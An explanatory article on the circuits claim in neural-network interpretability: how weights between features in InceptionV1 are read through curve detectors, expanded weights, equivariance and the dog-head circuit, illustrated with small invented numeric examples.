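# Circuits in neural networks: the claim that weights between features form readable algorithms

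## What the claim says and how weights between hidden layers are read

An artificial neural network computes its output by passing numbers through a series of layers, and the weights between the layers determine what it computes. Training sets these weights automatically, often millions of them, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. In research on the inner workings of such networks, a circuit is a small piece of the network that a person can examine separately. It consists of a few properties that the network detects in its input and the weights that connect them. The term got this sense from *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, which the online journal Distill published in March 2020. The second of the essay's three claims about neural networks is that people can understand circuits by studying their weights.

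### Neurons, convolutions and features

Most of the essay's evidence comes from one network, InceptionV1, which learned to sort photographs into categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Distill, on the page that gathers the articles in this series, puts the network's size at around 10,000 neurons. A neuron here is a small calculation. It takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies the function ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero:

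$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$ values are the activations (outputs) of earlier neurons. Activity in an earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Because the ReLU outputs zero whenever the total is below zero, further inhibition past that point doesn't change the neuron's output. This cutoff causes much of the difficulty in reading weights across several layers.

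InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes its input from a small window of the previous layer, and the network applies it with the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron is therefore one channel of a layer, and "3b:345" is channel 345 of layer mixed3b. With a five-by-five window, the connection from one neuron to another is a grid of 25 numbers, one for each position. A positive number at the top left means that the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one is active above and to the left of it.

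In their glossary, Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that depends on the image. Often a single neuron represents the feature. In other cases it corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. They call a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds, even imperfectly, to something a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

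### The wording of the claim

The second claim begins "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits" and later adds "These circuits can also be rigorously studied and understood." The first sentence is nearly true by definition. Any network has weights between its neurons, so if the neurons represent features, there are circuits. The second sentence could be wrong, because the weights between two well-understood features might form no readable pattern, or the readable part of a circuit might account for little of what its neurons do. Olah and colleagues write that they expected "something quite messy" but found orderly structures, often with symmetries.

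Olah and colleagues call all three claims "deliberately speculative". They follow the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly mistaken. Olah and colleagues think it is useful to state a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being wrong.

The essay presents its claims both as empirical statements about what neural networks are like and as normative statements about how it is useful to understand them. Either kind could be true without the other. Circuits might be real but take so long to read that other methods are more useful, and searching for circuits might still be worthwhile in a network that has few clean ones. The essay proposes a test for the empirical claims, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change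 after an edit to its weights. It acknowledges that this rigour narrows the scope, since a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the behaviour of the whole model.

### The weight between two features

A circuit is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and each weighted edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers. The circuits that Olah and colleagues study often have fewer than a dozen features, though the definition has no upper limit.

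If both nodes are single neurons, the weight on the edge is simply the one that the network stores. If they are directions, the weight is

$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

where $n_1$ lists how much each neuron of the earlier layer contributes to the first direction, $W$ is the table of weights between the layers, and $n_2$ does for the later layer what $n_1$ does for the earlier one. Take an invented case with two neurons in each layer. The first early neuron connects to the two later ones with weights 2 and −1, the second with weights 0 and 3. Let the early direction be (1, 1), an equal mix of both neurons, and the later direction (1, 0.5). Multiplying (1, 1) by the table gives (2, 2), and multiplying that by (1, 0.5) gives 2 + 1 = 3. In a convolutional layer the same calculation applies at each position of the window, so the result is again a grid.

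In the formula, the edges of the circuit depend on both the network's fixed table of weights $W$ and the directions that the researcher picks as features. Different directions would give a different circuit from the same weights.

### Why hidden weights are hard to read

The main guide to reading weights is *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article by Voss, Cammarata and colleagues from the same series. It compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, the version that a machine runs and that people find nearly unreadable. The weights correspond to the compiled instructions. Someone who takes such a program apart has to work out what each stored value stands for and name it, and someone studying a network has to do the same for neurons.

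Olah's later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), extends the comparison by likening the network's architecture to the machine that runs the program and the activations to that machine's memory. A weight of 0.8 between two unidentified neurons means almost nothing to a reader, just as a line of code such as "y = x + 5" is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. The comparison also explains why weights are worth studying. There are far too many possible images for anyone to learn what a network does by trying them all, whereas the list of weights is long but finite.

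Researchers often print first-layer weights as pictures. These weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the image, so a reader knows what one end of each connection means. Voss and colleagues describe three obstacles to reading weights deeper in the network. The first is that the meaning of both ends is unknown. The second is that the neurons of interest may not be in adjacent layers, in which case no stored weight represents their interaction. The third is the number of weights, since a neuron with a five-by-five window over 250 channels has 6,250 incoming weights and a layer contains hundreds of such neurons. To the best of Voss and colleagues' knowledge, nobody before the circuits project had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

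### Giving the neurons names

Researchers usually identify a neuron by feature visualization. A program starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the neuron respond more strongly. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, explains that the resulting picture counts as causal evidence because it departs from the noise only where doing so raised the neuron's activation. Voss and colleagues use these pictures as automatic variable names. In their diagrams, a small picture stands for each neuron, and the grid of weights appears between two pictures.

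The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. Fixing both channels leaves a two-dimensional grid of weights that can be shown as a colour image. To study one neuron, Voss and colleagues select the input channels with the largest weights and show their grids side by side. For two families of related neurons, such as the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and the earlier neurons that feed them, they show a table of grids, which makes any regularity across the families easy to see.

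A researcher can also look at all the input neurons at one position in the array, instead of one input neuron across all positions. The weights at that position form a direction in the earlier layer, and feature visualization works on directions as well as on neurons. This produces one picture per position, showing what the weights there jointly respond to. For a car-detecting neuron, the pictures show windows above wheels. Voss and colleagues note that one picture cannot show everything if the weights at a position respond to several very different things.

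All of these readings depend on correctly identifying what the neurons represent. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes reverse engineering a network as correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights between them. At the time of the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 percent coverage in the early layers. A weight is readable only if the neurons at both ends are understood. If the understood neurons were scattered at random, 80 percent coverage would make about 64 percent of the connections between early layers readable, while 30 percent coverage would make only 9 percent readable. The method therefore has its best chance in early vision, and success there is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

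### Reducing the number of weights

Because there are thousands of connections, Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights first. They do not examine the many small weights, and they say they do not know how much of the explanation depends on them.

Their other strategy is factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. The method they favour is one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Take six neurons, each with a three-by-three window over $C$ input channels. Their weights fill a table with 54 rows, one for each neuron and position, and $C$ columns. NMF with two factors approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones:

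$$W_{54 \times C} \approx S_{54 \times 2}\, H_{2 \times C}$$

Each row of $H$ is a fixed mixture of input neurons, and its entries cannot be negative. The entries of $S$ give the strength of each mixture at each position in each neuron's window. They can be positive or negative, because a mixture can excite the neuron at one position and inhibit it at another.

This works well on the high-low frequency detectors, a family of fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its window and smooth texture on the other, as when a sharply focused object meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* factorizes the weights from an earlier layer, conv2d2, into six of these neurons and obtains two mixtures. Feature visualization shows a generic fine texture for one mixture and a generic smooth texture for the other. The spatial part of the factorization is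 nearly symmetrical, with one mixture exciting a detector where the other inhibits it. The detector therefore adds up evidence for fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, and the positions of the two sides determine its orientation.

The two pictures could still mislead, so the team also fed the network artificial patterns of a single frequency. As predicted, one mixture responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both mostly ignored the rotation of the pattern. InceptionV1 also passes the signal between these two layers through a narrow intermediate step, which could produce a tidy factorization by itself. The team therefore repeated the analysis on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, which offer examples without such a step, and again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency mixture. The architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the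 whole pattern. Some neurons fit less neatly. Channel 181 of conv2d2 already responds to a contrast between textures, but its weights to one of the detectors are like those of any other neuron that indicates fine texture.

NMF can also give a quick, rough view of a neuron's weights. A researcher compresses the input channels to three and displays them as red, green and blue, so that all the neuron's incoming weights appear in one small colour picture. Without names for the channels, the picture does not explain what the neuron does, but it shows whether training has produced any spatial order. Voss and colleagues used this method to spot horizontal stripes in the weights of the last layers of some networks.

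Factorization has drawbacks, as they acknowledge. A factor may itself mix unrelated things. The ReLU also doesn't act on factors directly, because it applies to each neuron separately. And if every neuron has its own set of factors, the separate analyses cannot be combined into a description of the whole network unless someone translates them back into neurons.

### Expanded weights

For neurons in non-adjacent layers, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of the successive layers together and treat the product, which they call expanded weights, as if it were a direct connection. In practice, they compute it by taking gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly, through a copy of the model in which linear steps replace the nonlinear ones.

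InceptionV1's design constantly requires this. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced the network, explains that convolutions with large windows take a lot of computation when a layer has many channels, so a one-by-one convolution first reduces the number of channels. These narrow layers are called bottlenecks. Their neurons carry a lot of compressed information and tend to respond to several things at once, so they are hard to name. It is often easier to skip them and connect the wide layer before the bottleneck to the neuron after it. But expanded weights leave out the one-by-one convolutions' ReLUs.

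An invented example shows the effect. An input A feeds two bottleneck neurons with weights 2 and −1, and these feed an output neuron with weights 3 and 1. The expanded weight from A to the output is the sum over both routes:

$$2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1 = 5$$

When A = 1, the first bottleneck neuron has the value 2. The second would have −1, but the ReLU turns that into 0. The output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, not 5.

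We can add a second input, B, which feeds only the second bottleneck neuron, with weight 4, and set B = 1. With A = 0, the bottleneck values are 0 and 4, and the output is 4. With A = 1, they are 2 and 3, and the output is 9. The difference is 5, which matches the expanded weight. That weight is correct as long as every bottleneck neuron stays above zero, but wrong when one of them is switched off. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* similarly says that removing the nonlinear steps is "not a great approximation" of the model's behaviour, but gives a reasonable idea of the influence a neuron would have if the neurons in between were firing.

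Expanded weights, which are multiplied across layers, are sometimes simpler than the original weights. Neuron 3b:208 responds to a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs are five similar neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights to the layer before those five show their combined effect, a response to the absence of colour in the middle of the window. Across several layers, expanded weights tend to form smooth shapes that Voss and colleagues liken to drawings of electron orbitals but do not know how to interpret.

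### When expanded weights hide a connection

The most instructive failure in *Visualizing Weights* concerns neuron 3b:345, which responds to vertical boundaries between objects. Its inputs include high-low frequency detectors, some for fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, and others for the reverse. Both kinds excite it strongly, because a change of texture in either direction is a sign of a boundary.

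A stripped-down version makes the problem visible. Let detector L receive +1 from fine texture on the left and −1 from fine texture on the right, let detector R have the opposite weights, and let both feed the boundary neuron with weight +1. The expanded weight from fine texture on the left is then 1 − 1 = 0, and on the right it is −1 + 1 = 0. On this evidence fine texture has no effect on the boundary neuron. With the ReLU in place the neuron behaves like this:

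| Fine texture | Detector L | Detector R | Boundary neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| on neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on the left only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on the right only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires when exactly one side has fine texture, and no weighted sum of the two inputs could produce that pattern. It requires the nonlinear step, which expanded weights leave out. Voss and colleagues show the same cancellation in the real network. Channel 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed 3b:345, but its expanded weights to 3b:345 cancel out. A reader who saw only the expanded weights would wrongly exclude channel 89 from the circuit.

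One suggested way around this is to look for the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two neurons, which gives the best case for excitation. Another is to compute the gradient on a particular image, or on many images and sort the results into typical cases. These methods all bring actual inputs back into the analysis, so they lose some of the appeal of reading a network from its weights alone.

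Later work on language models found that multiplied weights can mislead even where the multiplication is exact. In the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, layers communicate by adding their results to a shared running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this to define "virtual weights" between distant layers, the product of one layer's output weights and another's input weights. Because the shared total is linear, this multiplication leaves out no ReLU. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a misleading virtual weight in a small one-layer transformer. The largest virtual weight leading directly from the text fragment "IN" to a prediction favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight did only harm.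 A large weight may therefore serve no purpose and be only a by-product of squeezing many connections through a narrow channel.

This matters in practice for InceptionV1 because the weight grids printed in *Zoom In* are expanded weights. The essay's current text explains that many of the network's neurons, including the curve detectors, sit behind a bottleneck. It says the grids show the one-by-one and larger convolutions multiplied together, which "technically does ignore one ReLU". How far a grid departs from the network's real behaviour depends on how often the bottleneck neurons output zero on ordinary photographs.

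## How InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from edges

The circuit the OpenAI team studied most closely ends in ten neurons of layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues consider these neurons a useful test case because they fall between features that most researchers accept, such as edge detectors, and features that many doubt, such as detectors for ears and faces. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are few enough layers from the input that a researcher can trace every connection back to the image.

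Those layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, which have 1,056 neurons in total. The team sorted most of these neurons into families by looking at feature visualizations, photographs that activate each neuron, and the weights into and out of it. They spent months on a few families but only minutes on many other neurons, and considered many of the families to be just convenient groupings.

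### From edges to early curves

The first layer, conv2d0, works directly on the pixels. Most of its neurons are either colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue next to its opposite, or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle. These filters are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks, probably because the training methods of the time adjusted the earliest layers poorly. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so if one responds to an edge that is dark on the left and light on the right, its partner responds to the reverse.

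In conv2d1, complex Gabor neurons combine these pairs. The layer is a one-by-one convolution, so a single number joins each earlier neuron to each later one. A complex Gabor neuron has positive weights to several filters with similar angles, including both members of a pair. If one filter computes the total $g$ for some edge, its partner computes $-g$, and after the ReLU their sum is

$$\max(0, g) + \max(0, -g) = |g|$$

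The complex neuron therefore responds to the edge whichever side is dark. Its filters cover different offsets, so it also tolerates small shifts in position. Without the ReLU, the two filters would cancel to zero, just as the high-low frequency detectors cancel in the boundary neuron's expanded weights.

The neurons of conv2d2 have a three-by-three window, so their weights can specify where each edge should lie. About a quarter of them are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to a short striped patch. Others detect corners, diverging lines or tiny curves, which they build from short edges at slightly different angles. Some of the tiny curve detectors respond most strongly to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radius. The team thinks this helps later curve detectors respond to curves of many sizes. At this stage a curve detector also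 responds weakly to curves that face the opposite way, which the team calls an echo.

The early curve detectors of mixed3a no longer need nested curves, but they still have echoes. The ten detectors of mixed3b have none.

Layer mixed3a also contains a neuron that detects black-and-white regions, and its logic is unusually easy to read. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so it roughly computes NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). In a simplified version, the neuron has a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 from each colour detector. If no colour detector is active, the total is 1 and the neuron fires. If one is fully active, the total is 0, and with two it is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron can therefore detect black and white without input from an earlier black-and-white detector.

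### The weights between early and full curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b take their main input from the early curve detectors and line detectors in mixed3a. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues start with an early detector and a full detector with the same orientation. The weights between them form a five-by-five grid, where strong positive weights trace the curve and the surrounding weights are zero or slightly negative. At each point along its preferred curve, the full detector becomes more active if the early detector finds a small curve with the same tangent.

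An early detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path. If the two detectors have slightly different orientations, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the detectors match better.

In an invented example, the preferred curve passes through three positions. A matching early detector has a weight of +1 at each position, and an opposing one has a weight of −1.

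| What the image contains | Total before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred curve, matching at all three positions | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| The opposite curve, opposing at all three positions | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| A flatter line that matches only in the middle | 1 | 1 |
| A wavy texture that activates both detectors everywhere | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |

The third row suggests why an imperfect curve or a straight edge might produce a weak response even if the neuron has no second purpose. In the fourth row, a neuron without inhibition would output 3 for the wavy texture, the same as for a clean curve. Such inhibition would also help remove the echoes that the early detectors still have.

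This reading covers only the largest connections. Olah and colleagues describe a long tail of smaller weights to other features, many of which they do not understand, though they saw no sign that these weights make the curve detectors fire for a second reason. The grids also show expanded weights, which leave out a ReLU.

### Ten orientations of one circuit

Nobody has to read this circuit ten times, because the weights rotate along with the preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the pattern with a definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function $f$ is equivariant if

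$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set. Here $x$ is the image around one position, $f(x)$ is the list of ten curve-detector activations, and $g$ is a rotation. Rotating the image has the same effect as moving the activations along the list. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would shift every activation by one place.

The weights have a matching symmetry. The weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ is about the same as the weight between their transformed versions:

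$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

The article shows this with four early and four full curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, which makes sixteen grids of weights, one for each pair. Each early detector excites the full detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. If the symmetry were exact, four of the grids, for differences of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, could be rotated to produce the rest. Olah and colleagues chose these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example looks tidier than the whole family would.

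Similar patterns connect other families of detectors. Colour-contrast detectors excite a line detector if the colour changes across the line and inhibit it if the change runs the other way, whatever the hue. Curve detectors feed circle detectors, which combine all the orientations and so respond the same way however the image is rotated. Small-curve detectors feed small-circle detectors in an early layer, and large-curve detectors feed large-circle detectors in a later one.

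The whole curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but equivariance reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave roughly a thousand numbers to explain. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program. A reader who recognizes the copies has to work out the function only once.

The copies aren't exact, though. One neuron in a family may have slightly different connections from the others, and some families have members missing. The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps in the range of orientations and a few smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two different orientations partly fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve features in the gaps by looking at combinations of neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the separate detectors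 as a "fractured view" of one continuous quantity, the angle of the curve, and finds a single block of features that covers all orientations as one connected region. If that is the better description, the number ten is an accident of how this network divides up the angles, but the weights between the detectors can still be interpreted in the same way.

Olah and colleagues also tested whether these families are more than a way for people to sort neurons. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, and forced half of its neurons to exist in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly because they had not tuned it, but its mixed3b layer learned counterparts of several rotating families from InceptionV1, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur. The team counts this as a successful prediction. The result is more evidence for the families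 than for the circuits, because they compared features, not weights.

### Tests of what the neurons detect

This reading of the weights assumes that the curve detectors really detect curves. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for this in *Zoom In*, four of which rely only on the neurons' behaviour, as shown by feature visualizations, photographs, artificial curves and rotated images.

The most detailed tests concern one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in about 11 percent of cases across ImageNet. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually well below the point of firing. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves like the one in its feature visualization. Weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero mostly come from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values come from curves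 more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, as expected from the inhibitory weights.

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks. To check this, the team multiplied each mixed3a neuron's activation by its weight to 3b:379 and used feature visualization to turn the result into a picture. These pictures show which properties of a photograph excited or inhibited 3b:379, and they showed curves.

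Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or no curve, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The team had drawn a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation, so strong activations were well represented despite being rare. The labels separated cleanly by activation.

The picture is less clean once the rarity of strong activations comes in. Most of the time the neuron is silent or barely active, and most of the images labelled as curves also fall in that range. The team attributes this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. It therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives that level's contribution to the expected activation:

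$$\text{contribution} = \text{activation} \times \text{probability}$$

If a neuron had an activation of 10 on 9 percent of images and 500 on 1 percent, the weak responses would contribute 0.9 to its expected activation and the strong ones 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55 percent of the expected activation of 3b:379.

That leaves about 45 percent from images that Cammarata did not label as curves of the right kind. The team attributes these to labelling errors and noise. When it made pictures of what had excited the neuron, many of these images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Looking at hundreds of curves had also produced afterimages that made faint ones hard to judge. The explanation is plausible, but the pictures are a weaker check than the blind labels because they visualize the neurons that feed 3b:379. Many of those neurons detect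 curves and lines, so one would expect the pictures to look curved.

To test the family as a whole, the team rotated photographs that strongly activate one detector and recorded the responses of all ten. Each detector's activation rises and falls smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one stops firing, its neighbour starts. Unrelated neurons that happened to respond to curved objects would be unlikely to activate in such an orderly sequence.

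Artificial curves let the team change one property at a time. A simple drawing can raise a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii, with or without colour or a filled interior. They respond weakly to straight edges, which can be seen as curves with an infinite radius. They also respond to angles when one arm lies along the preferred curve, and the response grows as the corner becomes rounder. This is what one would expect from a neuron that adds up evidence along a tangent.

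The same drawings revealed behaviour that the simple account does not predict. Barely visible changes in orientation or radius can shift the activation by several standard deviations. The detectors also respond more strongly to a curve with short lines sticking out of it, like the teeth of a comb. Such lines occur on clock faces and spoked wheels, so the stronger response might be useful, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds lines from edges. The team had several explanations but did not clearly favour any of them.

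### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an "artificial artificial neural network", whose weights people chose instead of training them. Olah set the weights without looking at those of the original network. According to Olah's slides, the rebuilt circuit has hundreds of neurons across five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights.

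The program could be small because the algorithm repeats itself. Gabor filters combine into rough lines, rough lines into lines and early curves, and those into full curves. At every step, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape that the next neuron detects. Every family consists of rotated copies, so a programmer can write the rule for one orientation and generate the others by rotating the grid of weights.

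*Curve Circuits* tests the handmade neurons and the trained ones on artificial curves. The handmade neurons' responses are close to the trained ones' over a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the weights, because a faulty step can go unnoticed in a vague description but would affect the responses of a running network. The comparison shows that the algorithm the team read from InceptionV1 is enough to detect curves, with roughly the right preference for angle and size.

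The handmade network doesn't establish that InceptionV1 detects curves by this algorithm alone, because two programs can give the same answers by different routes. It also doesn't show what the original's many small weights do. The comparison uses clean drawings. On colours and textures, the handmade detectors are less robust than the originals, so some of the weights the team left out must help on real photographs. These probably include the connections from colour-contrast detectors to line detectors, which help a line detector use a change of colour as evidence.

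Olah treats rebuilding a circuit by hand as a very high standard of understanding. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he said that one can start with a network of zeros, write the weights by hand, and even splice the result into an existing network in place of the part it imitates. He also said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. That gap looks worse given that the team spent months on ten neurons, although the team says it understood the basics of the family at first glance and spent the rest of the time on details.

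### A similar circuit in a vision transformer

If the curve circuit is a good solution to a common problem, other networks should learn it too. Olah and colleagues had already found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but those are all convolutional networks like InceptionV1. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention.

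*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for curve detectors in a vision transformer. The network's individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large learned set. In the second layer, they found features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover the range of angles.

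They then traced the inputs of one feature, L3#801, which detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors combine into L3#801. These steps occur in the same order as in InceptionV1, although the two architectures have little in common.

The evidence for these connections is of a different kind, however. The researchers did not read them from stored weights. They estimated how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one by multiplying a gradient by the feature's departure from its usual activation:

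$$\text{effect} \approx \text{gradient} \times (\text{activation} - \text{median activation})$$

The study also averaged each feature over all image patches to keep the circuits small enough to read. This removes the information about relative position that a five-by-five grid contains. The study can therefore show that lines feed into curves in a vision transformer, but not that the excitatory connections lie along the tangent, which is central to the interpretation of the InceptionV1 circuit.

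## How InceptionV1 builds dog-head and car detectors

Curves are simple shapes that the network detects early, so weights could be readable in the curve circuit but not between neurons that respond to whole objects. The other two circuits in *Zoom In* lie deeper in the network. One detects dog heads and runs from layer mixed3b to mixed4c, and the other detects cars and runs from mixed4b to mixed4d.

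### Two pathways for dog heads

InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to dogs or parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues identified a group that handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately. Their circuit diagram has fourteen neurons: two in mixed3b, four in mixed4a, six in mixed4b and two in mixed4c. Over three layers the neurons form two mirrored pathways, so a neuron for something facing left has a counterpart for the same thing facing right. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. These two stages overlap in mixed4b, where neuron 4b:418 already combines both directions, while 4b:429 and 4b:443, which detect a head with a neck, still keep them apart.

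In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies of a feature become less prominent in the middle layers, while horizontally flipped pairs become common. That makes sense for a network trained on photographs, where dogs often face left or right but are rarely upside down. They also mention short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same head, so these neurons differ in more than the direction of the head.

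The left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so the inhibition acts from one layer to the next. Detectors for left-facing heads have negative weights to later detectors for right-facing heads, and vice versa. A small difference in activation between the two pathways can therefore grow from layer to layer.

### Where the head has to be

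As in the curve circuit, each connection is a grid of weights, so it specifies position as well as strength. A dog that faces right has its head to the right of its neck. In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah shows the grid that connects a detector for right-facing, long-snouted heads to a head-and-neck detector. The head excites the head-and-neck detector only when it is to the right of the neck.

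The equivariance article describes a similar arrangement in neurons that respond to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite such a neuron on the side where the person should appear and inhibit it on the other side. Dog detectors mostly do the opposite. The neuron for the mirror-image scene has the same weights, flipped left to right.

Position also matters where the two pathways join. The positive weights to 4b:418 extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, which lets the snouts converge on one point. The middle of a left-facing head lies to the right of its snout, so a detector centred on the snout needs weights that extend to the right for left-facing heads and, by the same reasoning, to the left for right-facing ones.

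### From a sum to a union

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects two cases separately and then combines them in neurons that respond to either. They add that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some properties of XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

An invented formula shows how inhibition could have this effect. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activations of the left-facing and right-facing pathways, and let $k$ be the strength of the inhibition between them:

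$$\text{out} = \max(0,\; L - kR) + \max(0,\; R - kL)$$

| Inhibition $k$ | Only one pathway active | Both pathways active | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | sum |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | union (OR) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |

Without inhibition, two active pathways produce twice the output of one. With $k$ = 0.5, each pathway loses half its value when both are active, so the output matches that of a single pathway. With $k$ = 1, they cancel each other completely.

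Real activations are graded, and inhibition sharpens the contrast between the two pathways. Suppose a head looks mostly left-facing, with $L$ = 0.8 and $R$ = 0.3. With $k$ = 0.5, the left-facing term is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The right-facing term is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so only the stronger pathway contributes to the output.

The example leaves out position. In the network, the inhibition depends on where each head appears, so the responses to two dogs facing opposite ways in different parts of a photograph need not cancel. Olah and colleagues also don't quantify the inhibition, so it is unclear how close the real circuit comes to XOR.

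The ReLU matters here for the same reason as in the boundary detector. Without it, the formula reduces to $(1-k)(L+R)$, which is always zero when $k = 1$. Someone who multiplied the weights across both steps would wrongly conclude that heads have no effect on the neuron, when it responds to any single head.

### Why a jumble of parts would have been simpler

A neuron could also respond to heads facing either way by adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its window, regardless of their arrangement. This cruder method would not need separate neurons for left and right, but it would also respond to a jumble of the same parts. Olah and colleagues say they were "somewhat surprised" that training, which only adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors, produced the more careful solution.

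However, a footnote in the essay notes that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes, which bypass the left and right pathways. Some of the activation of a neuron like 4b:418 may therefore come from something close to a jumble of head parts. The essay doesn't say how much each route contributes, so it's unclear whether the mirrored pathways are the main mechanism or a refinement of a simpler one.

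Later work makes the mirrored pathways less surprising. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2024) studied why neurons in one area of the macaque brain, and in the late layers of convolutional networks, respond alike to left and right profiles of a face. They tested networks on 3D objects rendered from many angles. The networks responded alike to mirrored views of several kinds of object with matching left and right halves, including faces, even when the training images contained no faces. Their explanation is that learning to tell such objects apart produces mirrored features in the intermediate layers, which later neurons with large enough windows then pool.

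Both steps have counterparts in the dog-head circuit, but Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the second step by pooling over space, which doesn't require a precise arrangement of weights. Their account gives a reason to expect left-facing and right-facing features and a later neuron that responds to both, but it doesn't predict that the snouts will line up.

### Testing the dog-head circuit

Checking what these neurons detect is harder than it was for the curve detectors. In the slides of his 2020 talk, Olah considers neuron 4b:409, which responds to photographs of dog heads. It might instead be a snout detector with a large window, or detect a kind of fur found only on heads. Its feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged into a whole, which suggests that it detects heads.

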